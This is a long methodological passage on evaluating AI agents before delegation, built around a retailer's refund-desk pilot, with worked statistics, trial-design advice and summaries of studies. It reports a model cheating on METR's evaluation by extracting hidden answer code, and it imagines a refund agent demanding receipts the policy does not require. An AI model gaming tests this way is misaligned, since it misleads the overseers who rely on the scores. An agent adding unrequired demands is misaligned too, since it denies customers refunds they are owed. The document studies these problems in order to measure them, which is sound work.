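### How to count awkward cases

The main analysis excluded another 33 participants because the system rejected their photographs as too poor. Ten of them had the disease. Counting those ten as missed would lower the observed sensitivity from 87.4% to 83.2%. Readers can calculate this because Abràmoff and colleagues reported the rejected cases as a separate measure.

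In some evaluations, a rule of this kind changes the result drastically. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks that the model completes half the time. Length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task prohibited. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

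| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Excluding the doubtful cases left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, so it did not have to choose a rule after seeing the numbers. But setting a rule in advance does not fix weak data, and METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

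A refund agent can produce the same problem without stealing an answer. Suppose that in 40 of 1,000 routine requests the agent asks for a receipt that the policy does not require, the customer gives up, and the system closes the request. The agent makes 26 errors in the other 960. If the retailer counts the 40 closed requests as correct, the error rate is 2.6%, and if it leaves them out, the rate is 2.7%. The agent passes in both cases, but if the retailer counts them as errors, the rate is 6.6% and the agent fails. They should count as errors because the customers did not get their refunds, but a team that had already seen the 2.6% might find reasons not to count them.

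The retailer needs similar rules for requests the agent escalates, customers who withdraw, and hours when the payment system is down. For cases nobody foresaw, the retailer can let the outside judges choose the rule before they learn how it affects the result.

A retailer whose supplier helps run the pilot should agree beforehand that the supplier can't edit or veto the findings. OpenAI's communications and legal staff, for example, had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed no conclusions because of their review, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.

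### What the medical checklists add

Medical researchers have checklists for trials of AI, and much of their content applies in other fields. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents SPIRIT-AI, which covers the plan written before a trial and adds 15 items to the general SPIRIT checklist. Researchers must state the version of the AI system, how they obtain its input, what they do when input is poor or missing, and how people will act on its output. For the retailer, poor input might be an unreadable photograph of a receipt. Researchers must also explain how they will find and analyse the system's errors, or justify having no such plan.

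CONSORT-AI covers the report written after a trial. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* lists its 14 new items, most of which correspond to those in SPIRIT-AI. Researchers must also disclose whether the AI system's version changed during the trial.

The checklist closest to a limited pilot is DECIDE-AI, published in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022). It covers small, live studies and has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. It focuses on safety, usefulness at small scale and how people work with the system. The experts who wrote it dropped two items on health economics, which many of them saw as a separate subject, and made a comparison group optional because small studies rarely have enough cases to compare outcomes. Those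 choices suit a study that prepares for a larger trial. An organisation using DECIDE-AI for a pilot that ends in a decision to delegate would have to add both cost and a human baseline.

New versions of the general checklists, SPIRIT and CONSORT, replaced the old ones in 2025 and gave more weight to harms. The AI items still date from 2020, before chatbots were common in trials. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) checked 74 reports of medical trials against CONSORT-AI. Only 23% fully reported the AI version, and none fully explained how the researchers handled poor-quality input.

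Some of this is carelessness, but Ko and colleagues also find that the checklist itself omits the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each case, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary. They cite an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-4o four emergency cases 250 times each at five temperatures. When the cases included physical examination data, the model's leading diagnosis was always right at the lowest temperature and right 89.4% of the time at the highest. The retailer should therefore record the exact model, the instructions word for word, the settings, the tools and the date.

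### Can a fixed plan keep up with a changing agent?

A developer could object that fixing all this in advance suits a drug, which stays the same for years, better than an AI agent. The supplier may release a better model halfway through the pilot, or the team may find an obvious fault in the instructions in the second week. Sticking to the plan would then mean testing an outdated agent or knowingly letting it repeat a mistake. The DECIDE-AI experts also disagreed about this. Some authors think a system must not be changed during a comparative trial, but Vasey and colleagues see value in refining it during early studies, as long as researchers do so safely and report the changes.

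Much of the plan, however, does not depend on the model version. The retailer based its pass marks on its customers, its costs and its staff's error rate, and a new model changes none of these. The definition of an error also stays the same.

For the rest, the retailer needs a rule about versions. Any change that could alter a decision starts a new count of requests, while a change to the layout of the log does not. The team can repair a dangerous fault at once, but it can't combine results from before and after the repair as if they came from the same agent. The makers of IDx-DR followed a similar principle when they ran a new study for an improved system paired with a different camera.

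Vaccaro recommends staged plans, in which researchers state beforehand what they will change if an early result falls outside a certain range. The retailer might write that if the agent escalates more than 40% of requests in the first week, the team will revise the agent's instructions once and restart the count.

Any unforeseen change to the plan requires a dated amendment. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a test of an AI system that carries out research, the researchers registered a digital fingerprint of every file, which would reveal any later alteration, and planned to count five runs and exclude an earlier trial run. After seeing three results, they amended the plan to count the trial run as well. Because they disclosed the timing, readers can set that run aside. But even a disclosed amendment carries less weight than the original plan if it was made after seeing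 results. If the retailer makes such an amendment, it should report the result under both versions of the plan.

Dating a plan is useful only if someone checks the date. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, the report on IDx-DR's successor, describes the study as preregistered, but enrolment began on 3 March 2023 and the registration is dated 29 March. Nothing suggests that anyone used early results to write the plan, but a registration dated after enrolment began can't rule that out.

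Ko and colleagues point out that suppliers sometimes update a model without announcing it, and a version rule is useless if nobody knows the version has changed. The retailer can ask for a fixed version in the contract and run the same 100 old requests through the agent each week. A few different answers may be due to chance, but a sudden shift would be a reason to pause and ask the supplier whether the model has changed.

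Changing the agent every week also means that each version handles only about 750 routine requests. That is too few to show that serious errors are below 0.2%, and no amendment can fix the shortage. An agent that still needs weekly changes should stay in shadow running until the team can leave it unchanged long enough to test it.

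## How is the agent compared fairly with people?

The refund desk's limit for ordinary errors is one percentage point above the staff's error rate, so the retailer has to know that rate before it can judge the agent. Few organisations know how often their staff make errors. A refund desk usually records how many requests its staff close and how quickly. Staff learn of a mistake when a customer complains, and customers rarely complain about receiving money they were not owed. If a quarter of the desk's 160 monthly errors led to a complaint, its records would show an error rate of 1% when the true rate was 4%.

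In a pilot, judges mark the agent's decisions one by one and find errors that nobody would have noticed if an employee had made them. Suppose they report an error rate of 3.5%. A manager who compares that with the complaint records will conclude that the agent's error rate is more than three times the staff's. Without any records, the manager will probably compare the 3.5% with zero.

People's error rates on office work can be far from zero. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Workspace-Bench 1.0*, tested agents on office tasks that involve finding and combining files, and scored each result against about 19 requirements. The best agent scored about 60%, which is 40 points short of perfect but only about 21 points behind the 80.7% scored by people working with tools. Tang and colleagues describe the 80.7% as the result of human-agent collaboration, so it is not a baseline for people working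 unaided. But if the refund desk's staff already use an AI assistant to look up the policy, the pilot's baseline should include it, because the agent would replace that arrangement.

### Better than average, but worse at the same work

An agent that errs on 3.5% of routine requests does worse than the staff, who err on 2.4% of them. The agent would look better if it were compared with the staff's 4% error rate on all requests, but that rate includes the hard requests that the agent passes back to them.

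| | Staff decide everything | Agent decides routine requests |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 3,000 routine requests | 72 (2.4%) | 105 (3.5%) |
| Errors on 1,000 hard requests | 88 (8.8%) | 88 (8.8%) |
| All errors | 160 (4%) | 193 (4.8%) |
| Staff error rate on their own requests | 4% | 8.8% |

Delegating the routine requests would add 33 errors a month and cost £1,320. Yet the agent would look even better in the monthly report than before, with an error rate of 3.5% against 8.8% for staff, even though no employee had become less careful. The agent's error rate on routine requests is also 1.1 points above the staff's, which exceeds the retailer's margin, though confirming such a small difference takes many cases.

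### Assigning the requests

To compare the agent and staff on the same kind of work, the retailer has to sort the requests before anyone decides them. Software first checks the eligibility conditions, and the agent then labels every eligible request routine or hard. The retailer then randomly assigns each routine request to one of two groups, or arms, one decided by the agent and the other by staff. If the agent labelled only the requests in its own arm, it would pass the hard ones back while the staff's arm kept them, and the retailer would again be comparing 3.5% with 4%.

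Any rule other than a random draw may give one arm easier requests. Customers who write at night may have different problems from those who write at noon, and employees who choose what to give the agent may keep the requests they find easiest. The retailer should make one draw per order, so a customer who writes again about the same refund stays in the same arm.

The pilot may also change how well the staff work. If the agent takes half of the routine requests and the number of staff stays the same, they have more time for each remaining request and may make fewer errors. The retailer can give them other tasks to keep their workload about the same.

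In the analysis, the retailer counts each request in the arm to which the draw assigned it, regardless of who decided it. Medical researchers call this intention-to-treat analysis. Suppose each arm has 1,000 routine requests, and the agent escalates 60 of its own to staff because they turn out to be awkward. Staff get nine of those wrong, and the agent gets 26 of the other 940 wrong, so the agent's arm has 35 errors.

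| Method of counting | Agent's arm | Staff's arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request, by assigned arm | 35 of 1,000 (3.5%) | 24 of 1,000 (2.4%) | 1.1 points |
| Without the agent's escalations | 26 of 940 (2.8%) | 24 of 1,000 (2.4%) | 0.4 points |

If the retailer leaves out the escalated requests, the agent appears to be within the margin. But the staff's arm still includes about 60 similarly awkward requests. If staff also got nine of those wrong, they made only 15 errors on their other 940 requests, a rate of 1.6%. That would make the agent 1.2 points worse on comparable requests.

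### Marking the decisions

The judges need to apply the same standard to both arms. A judge might forgive an employee who bends the rules for a loyal customer but mark the same decision as an error when the agent makes it. If the retailer wants to allow such exceptions, it should write them into the refund policy so they apply to both arms.

Judges can apply the standard evenly only if they don't know who made each decision. The software can show them the customer's message, the order, the policy and the decision, but hide names, times and the wording of the reply. The retailer can test this by having the judges guess who made each decision. If they see equal numbers of decisions from both arms and guess right about half the time, they probably can't tell who made them.

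The retailer also has to measure how often the two judges disagree. Overall agreement is not very informative when errors are rare, because two judges who each marked a random 3% of decisions as errors would agree on 94% of all decisions. Suppose that, out of 1,000 decisions, both judges mark the same 20 as errors, and each marks ten more that the other accepts. They agree on 98% of all decisions, but on only half of the 40 that either judge marked as an error. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, is 0.66 here, where 1 is perfect agreement.

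Careless marking tends to help a poor agent pass. Suppose the judges miss a fifth of the real errors and wrongly mark 2% of the correct decisions as errors in both arms. The agent's measured error rate becomes 4.73% and the staff's 3.87%. The difference shrinks from 1.1 points to 0.86, so the agent seems to be within the margin.

During shadow running, the agent and staff decide the same requests, so the retailer doesn't need a random draw and the judges have less to mark. Suppose the two disagree on 45 of 1,000 requests, and the judges find the staff right in 28 and the agent right in 17. The agent has made 11 more errors, which is the same difference of 1.1 points. Requests they agree on don't affect this difference, because both are right or both are wrong. The judges need to mark a sample of those only to estimate the two error rates. Once the agent's decisions take effect, each request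 gets only one decision, so the retailer needs a random draw.

### Job interviews by a voice agent

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) compared AI and human interviewers in a field experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, the firm received 70,884 applications and found 67,056 eligible. A random draw assigned 40,103 of these to an AI voice agent and 13,557 to a human recruiter. The remaining 13,396 applicants could choose between the two.

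The voice agent told applicants that it was an AI. The agent and the recruiters followed the same interview guide, which covered up to 14 topics and allowed follow-up questions. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test. In every arm, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test results and decided whether to offer a job.

| Share of all applications in the arm | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
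|---|---|---|---|
| Job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, considers this unusually direct evidence about outcomes. It also notes that the main results are based on the 53,660 of the 70,000 applications that were assigned directly to an AI or a person.

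The percentages include applicants whose interviews failed. According to the transcripts, 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI, and 7% because the system broke down. Leaving those applicants out would have made the AI look better.

In a survey, 48% of the firm's recruiters wrongly predicted that applicants interviewed by the AI would be less likely to stay in the job, while 13% predicted they would be more likely to stay. The AI probably got better results partly because it was more thorough. It covered at least ten topics in half of its interviews, while recruiters did so in a quarter of theirs.

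Among applicants who made a choice, 78% chose the AI. They scored lower on the language test than those who chose a person, averaging 3.14 out of 6 against 3.37. If the firm had let everyone choose and then compared the results, the AI would have had weaker applicants on average. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, about later research with the same firm, reports that offering a choice also changes who gets hired, to the disadvantage of less experienced applicants. The refund desk should therefore not let customers choose their arm. Customers assigned to the agent may still ask for a person, but the analysis should keep their requests in the agent's arm.

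The experiment's main weakness is that the recruiters who judged the interviews knew who had conducted them, and in the human arm they scored their own. They gave the AI's interviews a higher average score, 2.01 out of 3 compared with 1.90 for the human ones. The AI may have interviewed better, or recruiters may have been more critical of conversations they remembered. A higher offer rate is therefore weak evidence that the AI found better applicants.

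Whether someone is still employed after a month depends much less on the recruiter's opinion. But a firm that makes more offers will usually have more people employed a month later, even if they are no better at the job. Jabarian and Henkel therefore also compared just the applicants who had accepted an offer. Of these, 60.1% in the AI arm were still employed after a month, compared with 56.5% in the human arm. This suggests that the extra offers did not go to weaker applicants, but this comparison is less reliable than the main one because recruiters' decisions helped determine who was in each group.

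A month is also a short time to judge an employee. The revised version of the paper, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), reports that the productivity of the people hired did not decline either.

The AI reached applicants sooner, but recruiters then took longer to decide. Among people hired after telephone interviews, the median time from first contact to offer was 6.7 days in the AI arm and 2.6 days in the human arm. The whole process took a median of 22 days with the AI and 19 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. A human interview cost roughly $2.48 at Philippine wages, and an AI interview cost roughly $1.30 to $3.03 depending on the supplier's price, so the AI could be cheaper or more expensive. These costs are adjusted estimates, not taken from the firm's accounts.

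Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI*, registered their outcomes and statistical tests on the day the experiment began. They listed retention as an outcome but did not specify when they would measure it, though one month is the firm's standard. The firm set the size of the arms and supplied the data, but had no role in the analysis. The paper discloses that Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended.

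The experiment supports letting an AI collect information for a person who then decides. It did not test whether an AI could make the hiring decision. A refund agent that asks customers for their order number and reason, then lets staff decide, would be closer to the tested setup than one that issues refunds itself.

### Why impressions can't replace the measurement

Staff may be wrong about whether an AI saves them time, though asking them is much cheaper than running a randomised trial. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, tested this with 16 software developers. They listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI on each task.

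Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

The developers spent less time writing code and searching for information when they could use AI, but more time writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. A person may notice how quickly a draft appears and overlook the minutes spent correcting it, although the study doesn't establish why the developers' impressions were so wrong.

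Becker and colleagues had the developers record their screens, which let them check whether the developers followed the rules. They found three cases of cheating in 54 recordings. Developers did not use AI in 16.4% of the recorded tasks where it was allowed. Those tasks still counted as AI tasks, so the trial measured the effect of having AI available, not of using it every time.

The forecasts also helped correct an imbalance between the arms. On raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer. But judging by the developers' forecasts, the AI arm had happened to draw slightly harder tasks, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 19%. The refund desk could likewise record the order value and the length of the customer's message before the draw, to check whether one arm got more complicated requests.

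Those results apply to early-2025 tools and to people who knew their projects extremely well. The developers also used AI as an assistant rather than delegating whole tasks to it. The difference between measured and perceived speed is more relevant to a pilot than the slowdown itself, which may no longer hold.

METR (2026) tried to update the result with a second trial, but found the experiment much harder to run. The trial began in August 2025 and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now finished 18% faster with AI (confidence interval: 38% faster to 9% slower). The 47 new developers were 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger.

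Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

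The timing also became unreliable, because some developers let an agent work on one task while they did another. METR is now considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or without AI, which would stop people from holding back individual tasks. However, that design might make the keenest AI users even less likely to join, and it would make an effect harder to detect.

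The comparison is easier at the refund desk, because requests come from customers, so staff can't withhold them, and software can time each one. But if the retailer waits until staff have handed over routine requests for a year, they may be out of practice or unwilling to take them back. The retailer should measure the human baseline before the agent changes how staff work.

### Describing the people in the baseline

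A human baseline is hard to interpret without knowing who took part. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of AI models, lists what evaluators should disclose about a human comparison group. The retailer could fill in the list as follows.

| What to report | At the refund desk |
|---|---|
| Number of people | Five, the whole desk |
| Qualifications | Four with over a year's experience, one new employee |
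| Recruitment | Everyone on the normal rota, no volunteers |
| Conditions and resources | Usual shifts, order system, policy and software |
| Performance | 24 errors in 1,000 routine requests, with a confidence interval |
| Differences from the agent's test | Staff can telephone a customer, the agent can't |

In a team of five, one person can noticeably change the team's error rate. If the new employee decided 200 of the 1,000 requests and made 12 of the 24 errors, the other four made errors on 1.5% of theirs. An agent with an error rate of 3% would be within a percentage point of the team's 2.4% average, but would make errors twice as often as the experienced staff. The retailer should decide before the pilot which baseline to use. The team average is the natural choice if the agent would replace the work of all five, but a manager who could train the new employee instead might prefer the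 experienced staff's rate.

Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, evaluators who have no human baseline should explain why a comparison was not appropriate or feasible, and give another reference point. For a service that no employee has provided, the retailer might have two experienced people estimate an acceptable error rate before they see the agent's error rate.

### Errors that repeat

Matching people's average performance may be too weak a standard, because an agent can repeat one mistake on every request of the same kind. Five employees are likely to misread the policy in different ways and on different days. If the agent misreads a clause about sale items, it may refuse every customer who tries to return one.

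Suppose 20 of the 1,000 requests in each arm concern sale items. The agent wrongly refuses all 20 and makes 15 other errors, which gives the 3.5% error rate. Staff get three of the 20 wrong and make 21 other errors, for a rate of 2.4%. In January, after the sales, 200 of every 1,000 requests might concern sale items. If the error rates for each kind of request stayed the same, the agent would make about 212 errors per 1,000 requests and staff about 47, so the gap would grow from 1.1 percentage points in the pilot to more than 16.

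Repeating the same mistake also has an advantage, because the retailer can fix it with one correction. If a clearer instruction eliminated the sale-item errors, the agent would make 15 errors per 1,000 requests, fewer than the staff. The retailer would need to count the corrected agent's errors on new requests to confirm this. Staff errors may be harder to remove if each has a different cause. They aren't always independent, though, since employees taught the policy by the same trainer may share a misunderstanding.

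Jabarian and Henkel see consistency as one of the AI interviewer's main strengths. Applicants are harder to compare when many recruiters collect the same kind of information in different ways, and the AI's interviews were more uniform. But uniformity helps only if the interview is good. If the AI's guide omitted an important question, all its interviews could lack it.

A pilot can measure part of this risk. The judges can record the cause of each error. In the sale-item example, one cause accounts for 20 of the agent's 35 errors but only three of the staff's 24. The retailer can then rewrite a failed request in 20 ways and give the versions to the agent and to several employees. If the agent fails on 19 of them and the employees on only a few, the agent has a systematic fault. The retailer can also use the error rates for each kind of request to calculate how the overall error rate would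 change with a different mix of requests, such as the one in January.

The trial can't measure a repeated error on a kind of request that never arrived while it was running, such as returns after a product recall. The retailer can test some of these kinds with invented requests and exclude the rest from the agent's eligible cases until it has evidence about them. It can also add a rule to the written plan that if a single cause accounts for more than a third of the agent's errors, the agent stays under full review until the team has corrected the fault and tested the new version, even if the agent's average is as good as the staff's.

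## How many cases does the pilot need?

The refund desk's pilot needs about 3,150 routine requests in the agent's arm because of the cap on serious errors, and roughly as many in the staff's arm because of the comparison of ordinary errors.

### The rule of three

Suppose the agent decides n requests without a serious error. Its true error rate may still be above zero, because it may have been lucky. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean requests in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

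(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small rates, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The retailer's cap of 0.2% requires 3 ÷ 0.002 = 1,500 clean requests. Looser standards require far fewer. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying control software trained by trial and error, needs 45 clean runs to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence.

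The rule protects the retailer from a bad agent, but it can also reject a good one. An agent with a true serious-error rate of 0.05%, a quarter of the cap, has only a 47% chance of handling 1,500 requests without a serious error, so the retailer would reject it more often than not. Planning for more requests and allowing a few serious errors makes a good agent more likely to pass.

| Serious errors allowed | Requests needed | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 0.05% passes |
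|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 47% |
| 1 | 2,370 | 67% |
| 2 | 3,150 | 79% |
| 3 | 3,880 | 87% |

In every row, an agent with a true error rate of 0.2% has about a 5% chance of passing. The retailer chooses to allow up to two errors in 3,150 requests. Even then, an agent with a true error rate of 0.1% would pass only 39% of the time, so an agent's error rate has to be well below the cap for it to have a good chance of passing.

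### Comparing ordinary errors

For ordinary errors, the retailer has to show that the agent's error rate is no more than one percentage point above the staff's. The usual sample-size formula for such a non-inferiority test is:

requests per arm = (z₁ + z₂)² × [a(1 − a) + s(1 − s)] ÷ (m − (a − s))²

Here a and s are the true error rates the retailer assumes for the agent and the staff, and m is the margin. The value of z₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% level, so an agent exactly one point worse than staff has a 5% chance of passing. The value of z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power, so an agent with the assumed error rate has an 80% chance of passing.

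If the agent is as good as the staff, both rates are 2.4%:

(1.645 + 0.842)² × (2 × 0.024 × 0.976) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 2,900 requests per arm

The number of requests needed depends heavily on the agent's assumed true rate. The retailer needs about 1,160 requests per arm if that rate is 1.9%, but about 12,800 if it is 2.9%, which is still within the margin. Small differences take many trials to measure in other fields too. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026), a study of how agents recover from failures, estimates that finding the best of several options takes hundreds or thousands of runs per option when their success rates differ by 5 to 10 percentage points.

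With 3,150 requests in each arm, an agent as good as the staff has an 83% chance of passing this test. It also has to pass the test on serious errors. If its true serious error rate is 0.05% and the two results are independent, it has about a 65% chance of passing both. A retailer that won't accept a roughly one-in-three risk of rejecting a good agent needs a longer pilot.

Shadow running can answer the question about ordinary errors faster. If the agent and staff disagree on 4.5% of requests and are equally good, the same 80% power takes about 2,800 requests in total, which the desk receives in a month.

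### Nine weeks at the refund desk

The retailer randomly assigns half of its 3,000 routine requests a month to the agent, which therefore takes 2.1 months, or about nine weeks, to handle 3,150. Giving the agent two thirds of the requests would shorten this to seven weeks, but the staff would then handle only half as many requests as the agent. This would lower the chance that an agent as good as the staff passes the test on ordinary errors from 83% to 68%. A desk with a tenth as many requests would need 21 months with an even split, and the supplier would probably replace the model before then.

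| | Result | 95% upper limit | Pass mark | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors by the agent | 1 in 3,150 (0.03%) | 0.15% | Below 0.2% | Pass |
| Ordinary errors, agent | 110 in 3,150 (3.5%) | – | – | – |
| Ordinary errors, staff | 76 in 3,150 (2.4%) | – | – | – |
| Difference in ordinary errors | 1.1 points | 1.8 points | No more than 1 point | Fail |

The serious error was a disclosure in which the agent sent its standard confirmation to a stranger because an employee had typed the wrong email address into an order. The retailer paused the agent, corrected the address and restarted the agent. The count continued because the agent was unchanged.

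The upper limit for the difference in ordinary errors is the observed difference plus 1.645 standard errors. The standard error is 0.43 points, the square root of [a(1 − a) + s(1 − s)] ÷ 3,150, where a and s are the observed error rates for the agent and the staff. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors instead gives a lower limit of 0.4 points. The agent is almost certainly worse than the staff, but the pilot doesn't show whether the true difference is above or below one point. Since the staff made 76 errors, the agent could have made at most 86 and still passed.

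### Looking at the results early

The retailer learns of serious errors as they happen, so it may be tempted to approve the agent as soon as the record looks good enough. Suppose it approves the agent after 1,500 requests with no serious errors, 2,370 with one, or 3,150 with two. An agent with a true serious error rate of 0.2% has about a 5% chance of meeting each condition, but a 9% chance of meeting at least one. More opportunities to approve the agent would raise that chance further.

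Ending the pilot early because of errors carries no such risk. Under the retailer's plan, a third serious error ends the pilot because the agent can no longer pass.

To allow early approval, the retailer can write a different test into the plan. The test tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with £1 and bets that the agent's true rate of serious errors is below 0.2%. Each request without a serious error multiplies the money by 1.0015, and each serious error multiplies it by 0.25. Each multiplier is the probability of that outcome at an error rate of 0.05% divided by its probability at 0.2%. For example, a serious error is a quarter as likely at 0.05% as at 0.2%.

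The gambler breaks even on average if the true rate is 0.2%, and loses on average if it is higher. In either case, the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in 20, no matter how often anybody checks. The retailer can therefore approve the agent as soon as the money reaches £20. This takes about 2,000 requests with no serious error, 2,920 with one, or 3,840 with two.

An agent with a true error rate of 0.05% needs about 3,700 requests on average to reach £20, compared with 3,150 under the fixed plan. But it has a 37% chance of finishing at 2,000, and a third error only delays its approval. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls such methods "anytime-valid" because they remain valid whenever the observer stops. They still assume independent requests and a fixed error rate, as does a related method for monitoring an agent's rate of harm in *Post-Audit Mirage* (2026).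 They also don't make rare errors much easier to rule out. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), they need somewhat more cases than a fixed test, and the number still grows in inverse proportion to the permitted error rate.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, use the same betting idea to estimate the chance that the next case will show a new kind of failure. They tested their method on records of real coding sessions, in which an AI judge and automated grouping found 538 kinds of failure. They needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind in the next session was below 10%. A refund agent has fewer ways to fail than a coding agent, but 3,150 requests may still not reveal all of them.

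### When requests are not independent

All these formulas treat each request as a separate piece of evidence. If one customer writes twice and the agent handles both messages the same way, the second adds little. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that 2,000 dependent observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones. A common correction divides the number of requests by the design effect:

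design effect = 1 + (requests per customer − 1) × correlation

If every customer wrote twice and the correlation between their two results were 0.5, the 3,150 requests would count as 2,100 independent ones. One serious error would then give an upper limit of about 0.23%, and the agent would fail. Few of the retailer's customers ask for two refunds in nine weeks, so its correction is small. A wholesaler whose requests all come from 40 shops would need a larger correction.

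*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes this mistake in a comparison of two versions of a coding system on 370 tasks. The tasks came from only 46 software repositories, but the first analysis treated the tasks as independent and gave too narrow a confidence interval. The retailer can avoid this by calculating its intervals from customers instead of requests.

Requests in the staff's arm are also grouped by employee. If the new employee errs on 6% of requests and the other four on 1.5%, the correlation between requests decided by the same employee is about 0.014. Because each employee decides 630 requests, even this small correlation produces a design effect of nearly ten, so the 3,150 requests count as about 325 independent ones. The retailer needs this correction only if it wants to draw conclusions about refund staff in general. It doesn't need the correction to compare the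 agent with these five people, because it has measured the whole team.

Errors can also occur in clusters. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) analyses safety-critical software, where one failure can corrupt the program's memory and cause the next. In some of its scenarios, a record with no failures justified less confidence than a record with a few, presumably because the clean record might be one long lucky stretch. The retailer should therefore check whether the agent's errors cluster on particular days.

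### When the model changes

Suppose the supplier updates the model after six weeks. The old version has decided 2,100 requests, and the new one will decide only 1,050 before the pilot ends. The new version's count starts from zero, so even if it makes no serious errors, the upper limit on its serious error rate would be 3 ÷ 1,050 = 0.29%, which is too high to pass.

The retailer can't assume that a model update will leave the agent's decisions unchanged or improve them. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared older and newer versions of models that mark essays. In all five comparisons, the new version was harsher or more lenient than the old one by more than chance would explain. In one model family, agreement with human markers rose after one update and fell after the next.

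The retailer can still use old requests by running the new version on them. If it makes the same decision as the old version on 2,040 of the 2,100, the judges only need to mark the other 60. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, set out when such a replay is valid. Nothing else, such as a tool or the model behind a fixed name, may have changed without the organisation knowing. The log must also contain everything the new version would have seen. The log falls short if the new version asks a customer for a photograph that the old one never requested, because nobody knows how the customer would have replied.

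They tested this on an agent working in an isolated computer environment. They could not tell from a log of 7,200 runs whether either of two stricter safety checks was acceptable, because the checks let the agent try again after a refusal and the log contained no such retries. They then reran only the cases that the checks had blocked, starting from saved states, and reached the same two decisions as a live test with half as many calls to the agent.

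For the retailer, a replay amounts to shadow running on old requests. It can show within days whether the new version is worth testing live.

A change in the surroundings can invalidate a good record even if the software stays the same. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) gives the example of the Ariane 4 rocket, which had 113 successful launches and three failures. Engineers reused some of its software in Ariane 5 with less testing because it had worked well. Ariane 5 flew differently, and the software failed on the new rocket's first flight in 1996. A new refund policy could likewise invalidate the record of the retailer's agent, so the plan counts it as a change to the agent.

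### When a pilot cannot prove rarity

To show that the rate of serious errors was below one in 100,000, the retailer would need 300,000 requests without a serious error. At 1,500 requests a month, that would take more than 16 years.

Self-driving cars present the same problem on a larger scale. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. This figure also follows from the rule of three. Covering that distance would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

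Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer. If their true death rate were 20% lower, they would need to drive 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing an improvement. That would take the same fleet about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock note that a non-inferiority test might need fewer miles if the cars were expected to be safer than human drivers but society would accept a slightly worse safety record.

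They conclude that test drives can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. They recommend adding simulations, tests of chosen scenarios and pilot studies, with regulations that adapt as evidence accumulates. The retailer can likewise use evidence other than a count of ordinary requests to support a claim about rare errors.

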